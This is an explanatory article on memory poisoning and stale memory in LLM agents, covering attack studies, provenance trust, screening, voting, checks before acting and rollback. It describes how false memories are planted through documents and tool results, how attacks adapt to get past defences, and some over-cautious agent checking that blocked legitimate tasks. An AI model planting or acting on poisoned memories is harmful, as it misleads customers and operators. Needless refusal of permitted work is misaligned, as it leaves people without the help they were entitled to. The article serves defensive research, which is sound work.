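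A saved memory does harm only if the agent later retrieves and uses it. When a later conversation was on a related subject, the memory system retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time, and the whole attack, from document to changed behavior, succeeded in 41% to 74% of cases for conversations and 3% to 66% for actions. On unrelated subjects, the attack never succeeded more than 5% of the time. A false memory about shoe brands is therefore mainly a problem when the customer is shopping for shoes, which is when the attacker wants it to work.

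### How honest records weaken an attack

Many attacks look strongest when the memory contains few other records. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated MINJA's medical attack with GPT-4o-mini in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. The attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but 6.67% of the time when the memory already held six honest records. With Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell from 53% to zero.

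These figures come from one pair of patients and one question, asked after 50 differently worded attacks, and both models are old. The protection also weakened when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, with the attack succeeding 38% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

The false records compete mainly with genuine records about the same patient, and a new patient has few of those. The researchers expect real hospital systems to be much safer because they hold millions of records, but that total may therefore matter less than they suggest.

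Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a larger test with GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems. They planted one instruction in one tool result, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks and counted how often it did what the instruction wanted. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of later tasks affected, and the second is the share of runs with at least one affected task. (The memory system Memora is not the forgetting test of the same name described earlier.)

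| Memory system | Similar tasks, memory empty at the start | Mixed tasks, after about 48 honest conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44% / 71% | 4.7% / 31% |
| Graphiti | 9% / 30% | 1.5% / 13% |
| Letta | 46% / 51% | 0% / 0% |
| Mem0 | 21% / 40% | 2.6% / 22% |
| Memora | 30% / 67% | 5.3% / 45% |

Part of the drop comes from mixing different kinds of task, but the honest conversations also helped by reducing how often Letta retrieved the planted content, from 56% of tasks to 8%.

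How reassuring the figures on the right are depends on what the attacker wants. A company that wants its product recommended gains little from influencing 5% of tasks, but a thief who needs only one payment sent to his account would care that the agent obeyed at least once in 45% of runs.

Planted content also multiplied, because an agent that acts on a false memory may save a record of what it did, which later looks like an established practice. In the tests that began with an empty memory, 37% to 63% of the tasks for which the agent retrieved planted content involved such later copies. Deleting the original record would therefore not fully solve the problem.

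Simply removing duplicates from an agent's memory would stop some attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an earlier attack on web-browsing agents that worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times.

### Limits on writing, and records of origin

The most direct defence is to limit who can change the agent's sources. The shop can let only the manager edit the policy pages, give each customer a separate memory, and stop the agent from saving instructions from emails or web pages. This doesn't require anyone to recognise a false statement. But the agent will also miss true changes that arrive by a blocked route, such as a courier's email about a new collection time, until staff enter them.

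An agent that has to accept text from many people can record where each item came from and trust it accordingly. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help* argues against judging trust from the text alone, because a false statement that sounds confident can earn a high score. It proposes taking the lower of two scores:

trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

Suppose the shop gives unknown websites a score of 0.3. A forged page written well enough to score 0.95 for its content still gets a trust score of 0.3. This limit must also apply to anything the agent derives from the page. Otherwise the agent could summarise the page, save the summary as its own note, and later trust the note more than the page.

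The same limit applies to true statements. If a customer writes that the shop's page lists the wrong phone number, her message gets a low score even though she is right, and someone has to check her claim before the agent uses it.

Srivastava and He suggest a stricter version for records of past work. After completing a task successfully, the agent would sign the record with a secret key, and it would ignore any record without a valid signature. They haven't tested this. Signing should block records that an outsider adds to the memory. But in MINJA the agent writes the false records itself, and these could carry valid signatures because a signature only verifies who wrote a record.

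### Screening before storage

The agent can also check each item before saving it. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave every proposed record a score from 0 to 1, based on signs such as unsafe code, irrelevance to the question and wording typical of the attack. The same design failed in opposite ways with two models:

- With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 proposed records, including honest ones. Nothing false got in, but the agent had no memory left to use.
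- With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 records, of which 54 were poisoned. All 82 had a perfect score of 1, so a stricter threshold wouldn't have separated the false records from the honest ones.

The score even took into account whether the agent's answer matched an answer key, which an operator wouldn't normally have.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried instructing the assistant not to save memories prompted by outside documents, and used software to improve the wording. With the best instructions, the assistant saved only 0% to 6% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs, depending on the model. When they then let the attack adapt to the new instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still saved none, but the rate rose to 15% for GPT-5.5 and 65% for Kimi K2.6.

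Combining simpler instructions with marks around untrusted text worked better for those two models, which each saved about 3% of the false memories, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still saved 56%. Operators therefore need to test a defence on the model they use, with an attack designed to get around that defence. *MemPoison* (2026) describes another attack built to get past memory systems that save selectively, and reports that it also survives rewording and filters for unnatural text.

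The improved instructions didn't stop the assistants from saving what users directly asked them to save. But that check didn't cover whether an assistant would still save a true change that it read in a document, which it won't do if it follows the instructions too broadly.

### Reading passages separately and voting

An agent that searches a document collection can answer the question from each retrieved passage separately and then give the most common answer. Each false passage can then change only one of the answers being counted. If the model read ten passages together, a single false one could mislead it about all of them, for instance by stating that the other nine are out of date.

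Suppose seven of ten passages support the right answer and three support the same wrong one. If an attacker replaces one of the seven with a passage supporting the wrong answer, the right answer still wins the vote, 6 to 4. Replacing two ties the vote at 5 to 5, so the method guarantees the right answer against one replaced passage but not two.

Each replacement can take a vote from the right answer and give it to the wrong one, which narrows the lead by two. If the right answer has a votes and the most popular wrong answer has b, the right answer is certain to survive k replacements only if

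2k < a − b.

In the example, a − b is 4, so k can be at most 1. An agent that declines to answer when there is a tie would at least avoid giving the false answer after two replacements.

The guarantee holds only up to a set number of malicious passages, and one attacker can write many. Zou and colleagues added five per question. To withstand five replaced passages, an agent would need at least 11 in total, even if every honest one gave the right answer. The operator therefore also needs to limit how many of the retrieved passages can come from one author or website.

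The lead is also smaller when few passages address the question. If two of the ten give the shop's returns period and the other eight don't mention it, the vote is 2 to 0. Replacing one of those two with a falsified one ties the vote.

Voting can give worse answers even when no source has been falsified. For example, to tell a customer whether she can still return her shoes, the agent needs the returns period from one document and her order date from another. With voting, the agent reads each document separately, so it fails because neither contains the full answer. Voting also takes about ten model calls instead of one.

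### Why these defences slow down true changes

An agent can't distinguish a forged page from a real update by counting how many pages agree. If nine pages list the returns period as 30 days and one lists it as 14, the count is 9 to 1 whether the manager corrected that one page or a prankster changed it, so a rule that only counts pages must give the wrong answer in one of the two cases.

Trusting the newest page would let the correction through at once, but, as noted earlier, an attacker can easily make his page the newest.

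The agent could instead wait until a second source confirms the change. The two sources must be independent, or the attacker can write both. But if the manager updates the policy page on June 1 and a colleague updates the help page on June 8, customers get the old answer for a week.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what is at stake. Let f be the share of reported changes that are forged, H the harm from acting on a forged one, and D the harm from delaying a true one. If a second source would always expose a forgery, waiting is better when

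f × H > (1 − f) × D.

If one reported change in 200 is forged, waiting makes sense only if acting on a forgery is more than 199 times as harmful as delaying a true change. That probably isn't the case for the shop's opening hours, but it easily could be for a supplier's bank details, because the shop might pay a large invoice to a thief, whereas paying the real supplier a day late usually does little harm.

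For the returns period, the shop can avoid the choice by making one page authoritative and letting only the manager edit it. The agent can then follow a change to that page immediately, even if many old copies disagree. Anyone who gets into the manager's account can change the answer for every customer, but protecting one account is easier than judging every page that mentions the shop.

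## Checking before acting, and repairing a bad update

Once an agent has saved a fact from an authoritative page, it can act on the saved copy for weeks without noticing that someone has changed the original. It could check every fact at its source before every action, but checks take time and money, and some mean bothering a customer.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a fact changes at random moments, r times a day on average, as in the earlier model of page changes. If the agent last confirmed it t days ago, the chance that it is now stale is

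1 − e^(−rt)

Let L be the loss from acting on a stale fact and c the cost of a check. If the check always finds the current value, it pays when

(1 − e^(−rt)) × L > c.

A fact that changes every 60 days on average has a 28% chance of being stale after 20 days. If a wrong action is 50 times as bad as having to check, the agent should check once this chance passes 2%, after about 1.2 days. If it is only twice as bad, the agent can wait about 42 days.

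The age of a memory isn't enough to decide whether an agent should check it before acting. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saved a delivery address 60 days ago. The agent can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

They also allow for checks that are sometimes wrong and for an agent that declines to act. Suppose there is a 28% chance that the customer's address is out of date. A check costs $1, gives the right verdict 90% of the time and doesn't supply the new address. Holding the parcel costs the shop $10. By their formulas, the agent should send the parcel unchecked if a wrong delivery would cost less than about $17, and check first if it would cost between $17 and $206. Above $206, it should hold the parcel without checking,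 because an address that passes the check still has a 4% chance of being wrong, and at those stakes the check isn't worth $1.

The AMV-Guard system identifies which facts an action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and runs only the checks that could change the decision. In simulated phone tasks, an agent that never checked took a harmful action in 67% of cases. An agent that checked everything took one in 24%, probably because some facts had no working check and some checks gave wrong results. AMV-Guard took no harmful actions and blocked no safe ones. A simpler version that didn't adapt its checks to earlier results was equally safe, but its checks used about 50% more resources.

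### Estimating the rate, and acting without a check

An operator can estimate r from checks the agent has already made. If a share f of facts turn out to have changed since the agent confirmed them I days earlier, then

r = −ln(1 − f) / I.

Suppose the shop rechecks 200 addresses after 90 days and finds that 10 have changed. That means an address changes about once every 1,750 days on average, and with the 50-to-1 costs above, the agent should check one after about 35 days. If none of the 200 had changed, the true share of addresses that change in 90 days could still be as high as about 1.5%. Each kind of fact needs its own rate, since stock levels change much faster than addresses. A rate can also vary within one kind of fact, as with students' addresses, which tend to change at the start of the academic year.

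AMV-Guard learns from past cases how a memory's source, age and agreement with other memories relate to the chance that the memory is wrong. In these tests, its estimates were off by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 32 for the simpler method of asking the model how confident it is.

If the agent can't reach the source, for example because the address system is down, it can ask the customer for her address. If she doesn't reply, it can take a step that is easy to reverse, such as having the parcel packed but not handed to the courier. Otherwise it has to compare the expected loss from sending the parcel with the cost of holding it. With a 28% chance of error and a $20 loss, the expected loss is $5.60, so sending the parcel is better than paying $10 to hold it. With a $500 loss, the expected loss is $140, so the agent should hold the parcel and tell someone which fact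 it couldn't confirm.

### When the agent can see that its memory is wrong

An agent may not need to look anything up if it can already see the current situation. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, tested whether agents trust what they see in that case. In SpatialSTALE, their test, an agent must cross a frozen lake, drawn as a grid of 64 squares, without stepping into a hole. It has a memory for every square, such as "safe to walk". The researchers then turn some safe squares into holes and some holes into ice, always leaving a route to the goal. The agent sees the whole current grid as it moves.

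The table shows how often agents died when about 14% of their memories were wrong and they read the grid as text. In the last two columns, the model first compared its memories with the grid and removed those it judged outdated, either all at once or ten at a time. Each figure covers 250 attempts.

| Model | No memory | All memories | Checked at once | Checked in tens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 66.0% | 31.6% |
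| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 34.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The models often followed their memory over the current observation, although Qwen was only slightly affected. In the runs where GPT-4o had all its memories and died, it had taken 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 on successful crossings. This suggests that it was walking straight into squares it remembered as safe.

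Checking memories ten at a time removed most of GPT-4o's extra deaths, but it didn't make memory worth having. The visible grid already contained everything the agent needed, so memory could do little but mislead it. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings would benefit more from checked memory. Better checking wouldn't have prevented the remaining deaths either. GPT-4o did no better with perfect labels for the outdated memories than with its own labels, and it sometimes stepped into a hole after removing the memory that recorded the square as safe.

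Checking was much less reliable when the grid was a picture. GLM-5.1 was good at identifying outdated memories in text, but with pictures it marked a "safe" memory as outdated 4.5% of the time when the square had become a hole and 5.0% of the time when it was still safe. The picture evidently had little effect on its judgments, yet there was no expression of doubt in any of its 6,400 explanations.

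### How often agents check, and what checking costs

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, studied how agents used a few checks. Each agent inherited six short memories about a business and could look up the records behind two of them before responding to a competitor's price cuts. One memory was a warning never to reuse a certain discount because it had driven customers away. In half the runs, a newer record withdrew that warning.

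The six models nearly always used both checks, but they looked up the warning only 20% of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text, they looked up the same memory 67% of the time, so a firm prohibition seems to discourage checking. In 150 runs where the warning no longer applied, the models followed it in 116. All 32 agents that had looked up the warning made the decision the new record supported, compared with 2 of the other 118.

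In a later version of the test, one added sentence told agents to prefer memories that state a limit on one of their options. This raised right decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150 without extra checks. But the rule led agents almost directly to the outdated warning, because that warning concerned the most tempting option and only three of the six memories stated a limit. Showing the date of the newest record beside each memory didn't help.

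It is less clear how often agents check when nobody offers them the chance, a question Mishra and Mishra leave to future work. Claude Opus 4.8's requests for a supervisor's confirmation, described earlier, show that unprompted caution can keep an agent from completing tasks. Given full transcripts of the earlier sessions, Opus completed 75% of refund tasks involving a revised amount, while Claude Sonnet 5 and the three main models completed all of them.

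Checking everything can cost much more than the checks themselves. When AMV-Guard's developers moved its decision rule to a second simulated environment, they got these results over 100 tasks, each run with correct and with outdated memory:

| Policy | Harmful actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 19% | 35.5% |
| Check everything | 6% | 11% |
| AMV-Guard | 8% | 28% |

Checking everything blocked 45% of the safe actions. A developer can also build checks into the software so that they don't depend on the model to start them. The agent in *PreAct* (2026) compares the live screen with the expected one before each step of a saved procedure. However, PreAct's runtime guardrails made no difference to its overall results, so such safeguards need testing too.

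### Accepting an update, or restoring what was there before

Checks will miss some errors, so the agent also needs a way to block bad updates and undo any that get through. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes takes effect either completely or not at all.

In MemTxn, every proposed memory must cite a passage from its source. Software checks that the passage is in the source and that it contains every word of the new value in the same order. If so, MemTxn stores the new version as the active one and keeps the old one. Otherwise nothing changes. If a shop's page reads "returns accepted within 14 days", the agent can save "14 days" but not "30 days" or "not within 14 days".

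In a test, the rule accepted all 60 supported updates and rejected all 179 unsupported ones. The test favoured the rule, because the researchers made the unsupported updates by adding a negation, reordering words or substituting words from outside the source, which are the errors the rule is designed to catch. It would let an agent drop a "not" from the source, and it would reject "two weeks" as a summary of "14 days". The rule also can't check whether the source is right, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. It would accept "14 days" from a draft policy that the manager rejected.

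Before making a change, MemTxn saves a list of which version of every fact is active, so that it can recover from a bad update. The researchers damaged several records at once, restarted the database and had MemTxn restore the saved list. In the hardest setting, with 64 facts of which 16 were affected, it restored the complete earlier state in all 272 runs. For two of the four kinds of damage, reverting only the fact that was supposed to change failed in all 136 runs. MemTxn needs something else to detect the damage first, and the tests didn't cover several faults in a row or the loss of the saved list.

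### Why removing the bad entry is not enough

Restoring the whole memory works well if someone notices the error at once. Suppose instead that the shop's returns period is 30 days, the agent reads the rejected draft on June 1, and the manager discovers the mistake on June 8.

| Date | What the agent did | What the repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Saved "returns within 14 days" from the draft | Withdraw the entry and save 30 days from the policy page |
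| June 2 | Wrote a summary: "returns within 14 days, free delivery over $50" | Rewrite the summary and keep the delivery rule |
| June 3 | Refused a return on day 20 and noted that the customer was too late | Correct the note, contact the customer and accept the return |
| June 4 | Emailed 200 customers about the 14-day limit | Send a correction |
| June 5 | Refunded a return made on day 10 | Nothing, since 30 days allows it too |
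| June 6 | Saved a customer's new phone number | Nothing |

If the manager deletes only the first entry, the agent can pick up the 14-day limit again from its own summary. If she restores the memory from before June 1, the agent loses the new phone number and its record of the refund, and might pay the refund twice. Neither remedy helps the customer whose return the agent refused. If that customer has already given the shoes away, the shop can only compensate her. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that correcting information doesn't reverse what earlier actions changed.

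Few systems can carry out such a repair. *Always-On Agents* reviewed 435 works on persistent agents and found that only 27 included a way to roll back changes. None reported how well recovery worked or what resources it required. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-MEM, after deleting, correcting or replacing a source. Between 70% and 94% of the affected items, including those derived from the source, remained in use.

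Their own method first takes every affected item out of use, then rebuilds those that still have enough support. In the shop, the agent couldn't use the June 2 summary until it had rewritten it. If the records of which items were derived from which are complete, nothing outdated stays in use, but much of the memory may not be restored. The method rebuilt 22% to 45% of the items it considered repairable in one set of tests and 5% to 33% in another. Attempting every possible repair recovered only slightly more and cost 1.3 to 1.8 times as much.

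*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the repair to answers and tool calls. Once someone has identified the faulty memory, the system follows its recorded consequences, much as PACMI does. It keeps whatever has other support and reruns the affected steps that the latest answer depends on. It corrected that answer in 85.3% of 150 test cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the error returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% after the language model's repairs, which redid more of the work.

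Actions outside the memory need separate treatment. *MemTX* (2026), a different system from MemTxn, schedules a compensating step for actions that can be reversed and records the others as permanent effects. It classifies tools as reversible or not in advance, so it can't represent a refund that the shop can cancel only until the payment settles.

### What to record

For the June 8 repair to be possible, the agent must have recorded the following as it worked:

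- The source of each memory and its exact version, here the draft rather than the published policy. A link alone isn't enough, because the page behind it may change.
- The time the agent read the source, which may be much earlier than the time it used the fact.
- Every item derived from the memory, and everything else that item relied on. The June 2 summary needs links to both the draft and the delivery page. *MemShift* adds the version of the definition used to derive an item and what wrote it, since a change to either can also make the item invalid.
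- Every action, with the tool, its version, the arguments, the result and the memories behind it. The tool's version matters because a default may have changed. The agent should also note how to reverse the action and until when.

Even a complete record doesn't show that a memory is valid. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a booking confirmation, which stays genuine and traceable after someone cancels the booking. If the agent leaves a link out of the record, the repair will miss whatever that link would have led to.

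The records also make deletion harder, because a log that quotes each memory in full can still mention a customer's diabetes after she has asked the shop to forget it. The log can store identifiers and version numbers instead of the text, which is enough to trace what a memory affected. If the shop needs the old text to restore an earlier state, its delete function has to remove those saved copies too.
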